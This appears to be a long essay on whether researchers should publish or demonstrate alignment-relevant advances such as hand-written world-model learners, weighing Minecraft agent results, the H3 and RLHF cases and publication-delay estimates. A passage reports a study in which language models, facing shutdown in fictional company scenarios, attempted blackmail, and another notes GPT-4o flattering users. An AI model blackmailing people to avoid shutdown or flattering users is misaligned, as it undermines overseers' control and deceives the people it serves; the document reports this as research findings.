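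| Outside review | Improves the estimates | Needs reviewers who understand the work and keep secrets |

These forms combine well. A small team with a working world-model learner could ask three reviewers first, then show the work to a circle of ten, and reconsider after six months. A lone researcher with no trusted contacts can't do most of this, which is a practical reason to build such a circle before anyone needs it. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted warned that if the field puts this off, it will have to spend time on it near the end, when time is most valuable.

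### When the inputs are guesses

A formula can make a guess look like a measurement. If the group isn't sure whether its demonstration has a $p$ of 0.05 or 0.6, or whether $T$ is one month or six, the estimated harm, $p \times T$, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 3.6 months. With a 72-fold range, someone who wants to publish can always find plausible numbers at the low end.

Averages don't fully solve this. Suppose a result is equally likely to be minor, with a $p$ of 0.1 and a $T$ of one month, or major, with a $p$ of 0.7 and a $T$ of nine months. Multiplying the average $p$ of 0.4 by the average $T$ of five months gives a loss of two months. But the loss is 0.1 months in the minor case and 6.3 in the major one, so the correct average is 3.2. If the benefit is 2.5 months, the group would publish when it shouldn't. This error is likely in practice because ideas that many people can use often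 also move the field a long way. Hobbhahn and Chan give a related warning that a few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are poor evidence that a major one will be harmless.

The group also can't easily learn from experience. If it withholds a result, it never sees what others would have done with it. If it publishes and capabilities advance, it still doesn't know how soon someone else would have had the same idea. Weather forecasters improve because they can check whether it rained, but $T$ is a comparison between the actual world and one that nobody can observe.

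The rule is still useful when the margin is wide. The theory note's benefit is five times its expected harm, so the group could underestimate $p$ or $T$ by a factor of four and should still release it. A world-model learner is harder to judge. Its supporters expect it to transform alignment research and its critics expect equally large effects outside that field, so $B$ and $T$ could both be large, and nobody has built anything similar enough to calibrate either. For such a result, the group would in practice choose a default and use the formula to explain it.

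## What a demonstration tells people who cannot follow the method

A commenter under Mayer's post quoted a hypothetical from another of his posts. Mayer asks readers to imagine a video of an algorithm that learns Minecraft from scratch in a couple of days and then finds a diamond in less than an hour, "without using neural networks (or any other black box optimization)". He thinks people would need little technical knowledge to see why that matters. He doesn't have such an algorithm, and writes that he wouldn't want the public to know about it if he did. He is unsure where the cutoff lies.

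The video is tempting because the alternative is to ask funders to judge the theory. As Mayer points out, someone who doesn't understand the concepts behind a mathematical formalism can't tell whether it makes sense. Funders can hire a referee, but a referee's opinion is weak evidence about an idea that nobody has tried. Suppose a funder gives a theory a 2 per cent chance of being right, and that referees praise 70 per cent of right theories and 20 per cent of wrong ones. After one referee's praise, the chance is

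$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{praise})=\frac{0.02\times0.7}{0.02\times0.7+0.98\times0.2}\approx 0.07$$

Now suppose a correct theory would certainly lead to the Minecraft video and a wrong one would do so once in a thousand cases. The same calculation then gives 95 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for everyone who watches. If a company that wants to build more capable AI also started at 2 per cent, it ends at 95 per cent too. So a group that posts the video to convince a funder also convinces its competitors.

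### How close real results have come

Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, build a crafting table and make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes in turn before digging deep underground. Researchers usually count twelve items in this sequence, ending with the diamond. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get one.

In 2019 the organisers of the MineRL competition challenged teams to train an agent that could do this. They supplied recordings of more than 60 million moments of human play, each paired with the player's action, according to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019). Agents in the final round were limited to eight million steps in the game, or about 110 hours of play, and six days of training. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition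 on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 662 submissions obtained a diamond, though the winning agent came within a step or two of one. That agent scored 61.61 points on average, while a team that won a prize for using no human recordings scored 7.87.

OpenAI succeeded with far more data in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out a player's actions from video alone, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. A second network learned to imitate the players in those videos, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs). A smaller version then practised for about 1.3 million ten-minute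 games, more than 20 years of play. It ended up finding diamonds in almost 20 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for human players given the same ten minutes. A network that started the same practice from random values never learned to collect logs reliably.

Google DeepMind's Dreamer comes closer to Mayer's description because it learns without recordings of people. One of its three neural networks is a world model, another scores the outcomes the world model predicts, and the third chooses actions. For *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained ten Dreamer agents for 100 million steps each. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play, although the paper gives about 100. With 64 games running at once, it took 8.9 days on a single GPU. All ten agents found a diamond during training, but by the end only 0.4 per cent of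 games produced one. The researchers also made the task easier by making blocks break faster than in the normal game, letting the agent craft an item with a single command, and giving it a point for each of the twelve items, which signalled what to look for.

Nature published a version of this work in April 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Later that year, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns from 2,541 hours of recorded play and practises inside its own world model, without playing the actual game. In 1,000 hour-long tests with an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface, it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in about 290 games and found a diamond in about seven.

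Researchers are still trying to shorten training. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares a new agent, Mirror, with the earlier Dreamer after about 10 million steps each. Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6 per cent of games and Dreamer in 1.7 per cent, but neither found a diamond. Mirror's test had only 128 games, too few to rule out that it can find one. An agent that finds a diamond in 0.7 per cent of games would find none in 128 games about 41 per cent of the time.

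| System | Human play it learned from | Learning | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL entries | Over 60 million recorded moments | 6 days, 8 million steps | None |
| VPT | About 70,000 hours of video | 9 days on 720 GPUs, then 1.3 million games | Almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| Dreamer | None | 8.9 days on one GPU, 100 million steps | 0.4% of games of up to 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recordings | No contact with the game | 0.7% of 60-minute games |
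| Mayer's hypothetical | None | A couple of days, no neural networks | One in under an hour |

Language models can now do much more in Minecraft than collect diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that finished the game by killing the Ender Dragon, without cheating with server commands. It gives two figures for the cost of the session, 810 and 1,620 dollars. It also mentions two community projects that had recently killed the dragon, one of them using a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. None of these agents started from scratch, because their models had already learned from a vast amount of text, and the web is full of advice on playing Minecraft.

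Much of the hypothetical has therefore not been achieved. All the systems in the table that found diamonds use neural networks. Dreamer learned without human recordings, but it took more than eight days, not a couple, even while playing 64 games at once. If Mayer meant two days in a single game at normal speed, that is about 3.5 million steps, and Dreamer needed 29 times as many. It also doesn't reliably find a diamond within an hour.

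The most important missing part here is a learner without neural networks, and a simpler version already exists. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple games from the screen image within 10,000 steps, without neural networks or gradient-based training. The agent represents the screen as objects, using statistical models that add new parts when a game turns out to be more complicated. In the reported tests, it learned from less experience than the neural-network agents it was compared with, and its world model had about a tenth as many parameters. But Minecraft is much more complex than these games, and nobody knows whether the same approach can handle it.

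### What the video would leave out

Finding a diamond no longer impresses anyone who follows the field, so the video would matter because of how the algorithm learned and what it was made of. The video shows neither, so viewers would have to trust the caption about both.

People who cannot follow the method couldn't judge reliability from a recording either. Even at Dreamer's success rate of 0.4 per cent, 250 games give a 63 per cent chance of at least one diamond. Playing them 64 at a time, as in training, takes about two hours. Anyone could then post a recording of a successful game and leave out the failures.

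The claim that a program learned "from scratch" is even harder to verify when the program is designed to be understood. A programmer who writes the learning algorithm by hand can also write in, perhaps without noticing, that wood comes from trees or that diamonds lie deep underground. The MineRL organisers banned such hard-coded behaviour, and Milani and colleagues report that a committee spent more hours than expected reading code to find it. Their entrants were mostly training networks, so hand-written rules stood out. In Mayer's program everything would be hand-written, and a reviewer would have to decide which lines describe learning in general and which describe Minecraft.

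So the hypothetical would need an expert, which weakens Mayer's claim that its significance is easy to see. But if the funder has to trust an expert anyway, the expert can run the test and nobody has to post the video, which suggests a way around the funding dilemma.

The final round of the MineRL competition shows how such a test could work. The organisers retrained each team's learning code from random values. They changed how the game looked and how the controls worked, so a program that had memorised the old version would fail. They cut the machines off from the internet and deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes, in case somebody had hidden a trained network in it. A funder could ask one trusted reviewer to run the same test on a world-model learner, read the code, and report only whether the program learned and whether it used neural networks. Only the reviewer would have to keep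 the secret, and if the reviewer is honest and competent, the report is better evidence than the video.

Even then, the funder might have to explain a large grant for an obscure project to a board or the public, and competitors who noticed the grant could guess that something had worked. The group would also have to hand its whole program to an outsider, whereas the video would have revealed only that the program exists. A smaller demonstration might be enough to raise a small sum. A learner that matched AXIOM at simple games would reveal little to competitors, since AXIOM is already public, but it would still show a funder that the group can turn its theory into working code.

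### What competitors learn without the method

Suppose the group posts the video anyway, with a caption that people believe. Competitors don't have the algorithm, but they can reconsider whether to look for it. A company might reason that a search is worthwhile if

$$P \times s \times V > C$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the approach can work at all, $s$ is the chance that the company's team will find the algorithm if it can, $V$ is what the algorithm would be worth and $C$ is the cost of searching. Suppose $V$ is a billion dollars, $s$ is one in ten and $C$ is 10 million dollars. With $P$ at 2 per cent, the expected return is 2 million dollars, so the company won't search. With $P$ at 95 per cent, it is 95 million. The company still knows no more about how the algorithm works, so $s$ may be just as low, but the demonstration has removed its main reason not to search.

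They would also learn from it roughly how much computing the result took. If the caption gave the training time as two days on a desktop computer, a small group with no data centre would know that it could compete. Even at a large company, a team that had trained a similar program for a month without success could conclude that it had the wrong algorithm and stop waiting.

The words "without neural networks" would do more than either of these. Most AI researchers work on neural networks, and the phrase would direct them towards the much shorter list of alternatives, including AXIOM's statistical models. This is an attention hazard, and the group can't easily avoid it, because the phrase is also what makes people care about the result. Without it, the video seems to show just another Minecraft agent, and a weaker one than those that have killed the dragon.

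Investors and officials can act on much less. The press coverage of Dreamer is a fair sample of what reaches them. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, reprinted from Nature's news pages, reported that the system found a diamond after about nine days of play and that it used a world model to imagine what might happen next. It quoted a researcher from a rival project, who said there was "no question this represents a major step forward for the field". It didn't mention that only 0.4 per cent of games produced a diamond. An investor reading it would have learned which approach to back and that experts admired it, but would probably have overestimated how well it worked.

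### AlphaGo and the 722 manuscripts

The best-known case of a demonstration that changed other people's spending is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Paul Mozur's New York Times article *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reported that two professors who had advised the government linked the plan to the match. They said the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians, and they compared it with the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which had frightened the United States into spending heavily on science.

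AlphaGo isn't a pure example, because DeepMind had published the method in Nature that January, along with an earlier win over the European champion, so specialists could have read the paper before the match. The example is still informative about people who couldn't follow the paper, since the match persuaded them, by the professors' account. That account comes from only two advisers, and a government plan of that size must have had other causes. The plan also covered AI in general, so the match raised interest in the whole field, not just in AlphaGo's method.

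A convincing demonstration of an understood design could have the narrower effect of starting a race to build such designs. Companies and governments already spend enormous sums on trained networks, so one more impressive network changes their plans only a little. Hardly anyone is paying for hand-written learners on that scale, so Kokotajlo's argument that rivals are already racing as hard as they can doesn't apply to them.

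A more recent release withheld the method. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it hasn't released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Outsiders can run the checker themselves, so they don't have to trust OpenAI that the mathematics in the checked proofs is right. This makes these manuscripts much better evidence of what is possible than a video of a game. But a proof doesn't show how the model was trained, how much computing power went into finding the proof, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. It is too early to know whether the release will change what anyone else spends, and the effect may be hard to see because OpenAI's main competitors were already building similar models.

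A group with an understood design could copy this by choosing a task whose answers are easy to check and publishing only the answers. Outsiders would then learn that the group had a valuable system, but not that the system contained no neural networks. This would work well for an anonymous group but badly for Mayer, who has already publicly described what he is trying to build, so competitors could guess the approach from his name.

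### Demonstrations as warnings

The attention a demonstration attracts may also have benefits. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing information about the abilities and limits of existing systems, especially agents built from language models, makes the world considerably safer, even though it may also attract investment. If people understand how capable these agents are, companies are more likely to take precautions in time and governments are more likely to make sensible rules.

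He had two further reasons to worry less about speeding up such agents. The agents tend to work in steps written in ordinary language, which people can read and check, so he considered them a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. He also thought that if everyone neglected easy improvements for years, somebody might eventually make them all at once, leaving people less time to react.

Only part of this applies to understood designs. Officials would be better prepared for a cheap world-model learner if they knew one existed. People could also read its planner, though the world model would be mostly unlabelled. But Christiano was defending information about systems that many companies already had, and outsiders could have run much the same tests. In Mayer's hypothetical, only one group has the algorithm. The worry about sudden jumps could even count against a demonstration, since Byrnes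 expects an understood design to make such a jump more likely.

A good warning also has to be recognisable as a warning. Scientific American presented Dreamer as a scientific success that might help robotics, and its article doesn't discuss any danger. An AI system that found a Minecraft diamond by a different method would probably get the same coverage. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by contrast, reported behaviour that people could recognise as wrong without technical knowledge. It tested 16 language models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model had access to company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The scenario was artificial, and Anthropic reported no such behaviour in real use.

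Anthropic also revealed few secrets in that demonstration. The models were already on sale, and someone who copied the experiment would get a worrying test result, not a better model. With a world-model learner, it is much harder to show the danger without showing people how to build something more dangerous, because the learner is alarming for how well it learns.

The group could warn governments privately instead, but this might encourage them to compete. Politicians seem to have seen AlphaGo as a reason to spend money, and an official who hears that a few people can build a powerful learner on a desktop computer might decide that the country should have one first. The warning would still have to mention the desktop computer, because rules that track large data centres would miss a system that doesn't use them. This detail is the most useful part of the warning, but also the most likely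 to encourage a competitor.

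## Whether published alignment research has made AI systems more capable

Some of the results that people worry about have been public for years, so we can see how developers of more capable AI have used them. There are few examples, and nearly all involve trained networks. One finding from interpretability research contributed to a new kind of language model, which didn't replace the usual kind. One method from alignment research became a standard part of commercial chatbots, and people still disagree about how much it sped up AI progress.

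### H3 and the tests it borrowed

Almost all leading language models are transformers. Their central part, attention, compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so twice as much text means about four times as many comparisons. A state space model keeps a running summary of the text instead and updates it at each token:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

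Here $u_i$ is the new input, $x_i$ is the summary, $y_i$ is the output, and training sets the four matrices. For a text of length $N$, the amount of computation grows roughly as $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$. But these models were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why, using tests based on interpretability research.

Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat whatever followed it. They argued that this ability accounts for most of a transformer's skill at picking up patterns from its prompt. In one of the tests, a model reads about 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then gets "a" again and should answer "2". Attention scored 100 per cent on both. An existing state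 space model, S4D, scored 36 per cent on the marker test and 86 per cent on the pairs. Another, Gated State Spaces (GSS), scored 7 and 78 per cent. Guessing would score 5 and 25 per cent.

The failures suggested that state space models couldn't recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens far apart. Fu and colleagues built a layer, H3, to do both. One part holds the previous token for a step, so it still holds "a" when "2" arrives, and a multiplication lets "2" into a longer-lasting store. When "a" appears again, another multiplication lets "2" out. H3 scored 100 and 99.8 per cent.

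The layer also helped with real text. The researchers trained several small models of about 125 million parameters each on the same web pages and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

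H3 nearly matched the transformer without attention and beat it with two attention layers. But GSS, which had failed the borrowed tests, did almost as well as H3 when it also had two attention layers. So induction heads contributed little to the win over the transformer, though they may explain much of the improvement in the version without attention.

The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, better than the 5.7 of a transformer of the same size. It averaged 56.8 per cent on a set of language tasks, compared with 55.5 for the best comparable transformer. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. The paper also described a faster way to run such models on graphics processors, but this was ordinary engineering and did not draw on interpretability research.

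*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as a warning. Its author had thought capability gains from interpretability were mostly theoretical until the H3 paper, and found that the paper on a successor, Hyena, also credited research on the inner workings of transformers. The author didn't expect either to bring powerful AI much sooner, or H3's kind of architecture to become the best available, but worried that understanding had led to capability gains at all. The author saw this as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also thought secrecy would have serious downsides, and stayed undecided.

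Chan, in what is evidently his comment on that post, thought the case should barely change anyone's mind. Other designers had credited interpretability before, but he knew of no real advance that had come from it and still worked at larger scale. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping when scaled up. When asked for exceptions besides attention, someone listed shortcut connections between layers, a way of normalising values inside the network, and better ways to represent word order.

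H3 did lead to later models. Tri Dao, one of its two lead authors, later co-wrote Mamba, a state space model that adapts the H3 layer, and companies including Nvidia have released models that mix Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say how much of Mamba's success traces back to induction heads. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't check whether those models use any of this work.

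### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that Leake had in mind when she said one product of safety research could matter a great deal. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ so that the scores predict the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

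If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF. He later called the method a "basic solution" that would let people work on harder alignment problems, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* recounts. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains that many researchers at the time considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to move on to schemes in which AI systems help people judge, which nobody could build without getting the simple version to work.

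He worked on this at OpenAI, and a colleague helped him try the method on a language model in mid-2017. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI formed a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project the next year. Others eventually put the method into products such as ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. A reviewer who had judged the idea by the 2017 prototype would probably have called it harmless. Soares feared this sort of mistake when he compared alignment insights with probability theory.

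RLHF has clearly lasted, but its effect on the pace of AI is disputed. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as ten billion dollars of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The commenter attributed most of this to RLHF, since it seemed to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano (apparently, judging from the thread) replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

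Two comparisons might have settled this, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI had offered text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning and then text-davinci-003 with it, and Christiano considered the difference modest. But the older model had already learned to imitate the outputs people rated highest, so this comparison tests the reinforcement learning more than the human feedback. The newer model may also have had different training data. The other comparison was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable" and took it as a sign of what chatbots would be like without RLHF. But it was only an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

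The two came closer to agreeing once they discussed total AI investment. The commenter put it at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The commenter answered that this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives a crude estimate of three to ten weeks. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than that.

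Christiano's guess for his own contribution between 2017 and 2020 was lower still, at a few days. He pointed out that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying hard to speed it up, so any progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total. He also expected others to adopt RLHF eventually. The commenter objected that Anthropic was the only other capability-focused company to set up its own version before ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there. Someone else argued that if RLHF was bound to happen, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that most research matters only because it brings results sooner, which applies to both its benefits and its harms.

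This case is weaker evidence about the effects of publication than people on either side tend to assume. OpenAI employed the researchers, paid for the work and sold the product. A rule against sharing the research outside the company would not have stopped ChatGPT, though it might have slowed the competitors who copied it. A small independent group with a system designed to be understood is in a different position, because it has no product team of its own.

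### The gains Potts counts

Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks interpretability researchers get too little credit for improving AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) says one could make a very long list of improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a way to see which parts of an image a network responds to, and used it to find a design that was then the best at classifying a standard set of photographs. Others studied vision networks and improved them with "register tokens", extra inputs that carry no part of the picture but give the network somewhere to keep information. Potts also counts the H3 architecture and work on odd patterns of attention, such as "attention sinks", tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason.

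Potts's example with the largest consequences is probably word order. Early transformers gave each position in a text its own code, which works badly at position 5,000 if training stopped at 2,000. Researchers studied the failure and found schemes that worked better on long texts. Potts says these schemes helped make today's very long prompts possible, and that scaling up the old codes would not have been enough. Better handling of word order was also on the list of exceptions under the H3 post, so people who disagree about the general record agree on this case.

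| What researchers published | Who used it | What improved | Did it last in leading systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The designers of H3 | Language models without attention | Not as H3, though related layers survive in some hybrids |
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI, then its competitors | Chatbots' answers | Yes |
| Zeiler and Fergus's image method | Zeiler and Fergus | Image classification | No, better networks replaced theirs |
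| Studies of word-order codes | Transformer designers | The length of text a model can handle | Yes |

However, Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis and trial and error, as long as someone was trying to work out how a network learns or behaves. By that standard, almost every improvement in AI involves interpretability, and most of the people responsible weren't doing alignment research. His list therefore shows that understanding networks can make them better, but not that alignment researchers caused much of the improvement.

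Potts is gloomier about safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users extremely, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at its internal values. Potts hopes interpretability will eventually help with safety, but says he still has no success story to point to. By his account, published interpretability research has so far done more for capabilities than for safety, though he wants more of it.

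### How far safety scores track general ability

Which individual cases turn up depends on who looks for them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) more systematically examines a related question, whether a model that scores better on a safety test is safer or just more capable.

The researchers collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers used principal component analysis to find the single weighted mix of scores that varied most between models. This mix captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100 per cent means the same order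 and −100 per cent the reverse. General-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the researchers treated anything under 40 per cent as low.

| Safety test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Long-text questions for research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
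| Human-preference alignment (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Social bias (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Avoiding flattery (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests mostly tracked general ability. A company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice called "safetywashing".

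Whether a property correlates with accuracy can depend on how people measure it. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. One measure had a correlation of only 20 per cent with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent. The Brier score also rewards knowing more. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten. But the second forecaster knows more, and so gets a better Brier score, 0.09 rather than 0.25 (lower is better).

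None of this measures the effect of publishing. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to do better on a safety test, and this could be entirely because capability raises the safety score. The study is more useful as a warning about intuitive judgement. It lists intuitive arguments for and against working on most of the safety areas it covers, and concludes that they predict the correlations poorly. A group that sorts its results by kind, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggest, would be relying on similar arguments.

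The figures also describe an older generation of models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. Measuring them for systems designed to be understood would be harder, because it requires dozens of comparable systems and none exist.

### Scaling and hand-built structure

The strongest reason to expect little harm from publishing an understood design is that the design probably won't work very well. In "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods which make good use of growing computing power keep beating methods with human knowledge built in. A finding by Ren and colleagues fits this argument. They ranked models that had not yet had chat training by computing power and by general ability, and the two rankings had a correlation of 96.5 per cent.

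Sutton's warning applies only partly to Mayer's project. Sutton named search and learning as the methods that do scale, and Mayer wants to write a general learner and a general planner, not to write in facts about tyres. Potts makes a similar point about interpretability, where the word-order schemes came from studying networks closely but didn't build any human knowledge into them. But Sutton's lesson suggests that if a hand-written learner contains its author's assumptions about what a concept looks like, those assumptions will help at first and get in the way later. Nobody has shown that people can write a general learner without such assumptions.

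If the design fails for this reason, it will do little harm, but it also won't protect anyone, because developers will keep using neural networks. A commenter under the H3 case study suggested developing methods so unlike the leading models that improvements wouldn't carry over, but still good enough to be useful. The commenter proposed spectral methods, which analyse a problem through special directions of a matrix, as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages. These reportedly worked better than neural networks for testing the security of certain ciphers, though the commenter didn't yet know how to build many-layered systems with them.

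The commenter also hoped that these methods would one day compete with neural networks at general tasks. At that point, being unlike neural networks would no longer make the methods safe to publish, because builders would switch to them instead of borrowing from them. Another commenter doubted the methods would get that far without regulation, and compared the plan to building a very safe campfire next to someone building a huge bonfire.

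Another critic under the same post argued that Anthropic's work on transformers had mostly helped capability researchers, because it explored the whole system and there are more easy capability gains to find by accident than easy alignment gains. The critic preferred work aimed narrowly at a model's values, such as a method that steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Mayer's search for structure in the world is also highly exploratory. One reply to the critic is that if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may not help much, while a single workable route to alignment could help enormously.

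Christiano's argument about accidental progress applies poorly to research on AI systems designed to be understood. He relied on safety researchers being a small part of a crowded field and not trying to build more capable systems. Researchers who design understandable systems are trying to build the working parts of a more capable system, and few others are exploring similar designs.

### Why many small cases say little about a large one

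Suppose researchers have published 20 alignment results and none of them made a large difference to capabilities. If each result had a probability $q$ of making a large difference, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$(1-q)^{20}$$

If $q$ is 10 per cent, the chance of a clean record is about 12 per cent, so the record is decent evidence against a risk that high. If $q$ is 1 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent, so the record does little to distinguish that risk from no risk at all.

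That 1 per cent could still account for most of the harm. If an ordinary result brings powerful AI forward by a hundredth of a month and a rare one by two years, the average is about a quarter of a month, or 25 times the effect of an ordinary result. A researcher who looked only at typical papers would badly underestimate that average. Chan argued in his comment on H3 that so few advances last that people can learn very little from each case, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

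The real record isn't even a fair sample of 20 cases. People notice a case when designers credit earlier research, as H3's designers did, but designers can overstate how much that research helped. Companies can also use a published finding without telling anyone, so some gains are never recorded. RLHF is hard to class as a small or large case because the people who know it best estimate its effect at anywhere from days to a couple of months, with some chance of much more.

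More fundamentally, these were mostly improvements to systems that already worked. H3 predicted text slightly better and generated it up to 2.4 times as fast. Byrnes expects that a successful system designed to be understood would need orders of magnitude less computing power than a language model. He may be wrong, but the papers about attention can't show that, because none of them tried to replace the whole system.

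A group can get better evidence by testing its own program, which it can do without publishing it. It could measure how often the learner's predictions are wrong after 1, 10 and 100 hours of computing. If the error falls from 40 per cent to 36 and then 35, extra computing is hardly helping, and the scaling argument is some reason for the group to worry less. If it falls from 40 to 20 and then 10, the learner is improving with more computing, as the methods that usually won have done, and what happened to H3 shouldn't reassure the group much.

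## How much time withholding a result buys

A group that keeps a result to itself delays other people only until someone leaks it or finds it independently. The cutoff rule counts this delay as $T$. Say $n$ other groups are looking for the result, each would find it at a rate of $r$ per year, and leaks happen at a rate of $\ell$ per year. If these rates stay steady, the average delay in years is

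$$T = \frac{1}{nr+\ell}$$

With 20 groups and both rates at 0.1, the delay is just under six months. With two groups, it is three years and four months. Preventing every leak would add only about nine days with 20 groups, but 20 months with two. These numbers are invented, and real rates change as people learn more. Dates from some past cases show how long real delays lasted, though none of those cases involves an understood design.

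### Fission in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle hits an atomic nucleus and releases two or more particles, each of which can hit another nucleus. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, for more than five years Szilard was the only person to concentrate on these problems. Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

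In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that physicists in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might work after all. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's team published in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

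By then, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had independently found the same thing. Silence from only one team would have delayed the news by weeks at most. But Weart writes that no one else was doing a similar experiment, though both teams believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question. Together, the two laboratories could have kept the secret for longer than either expected.

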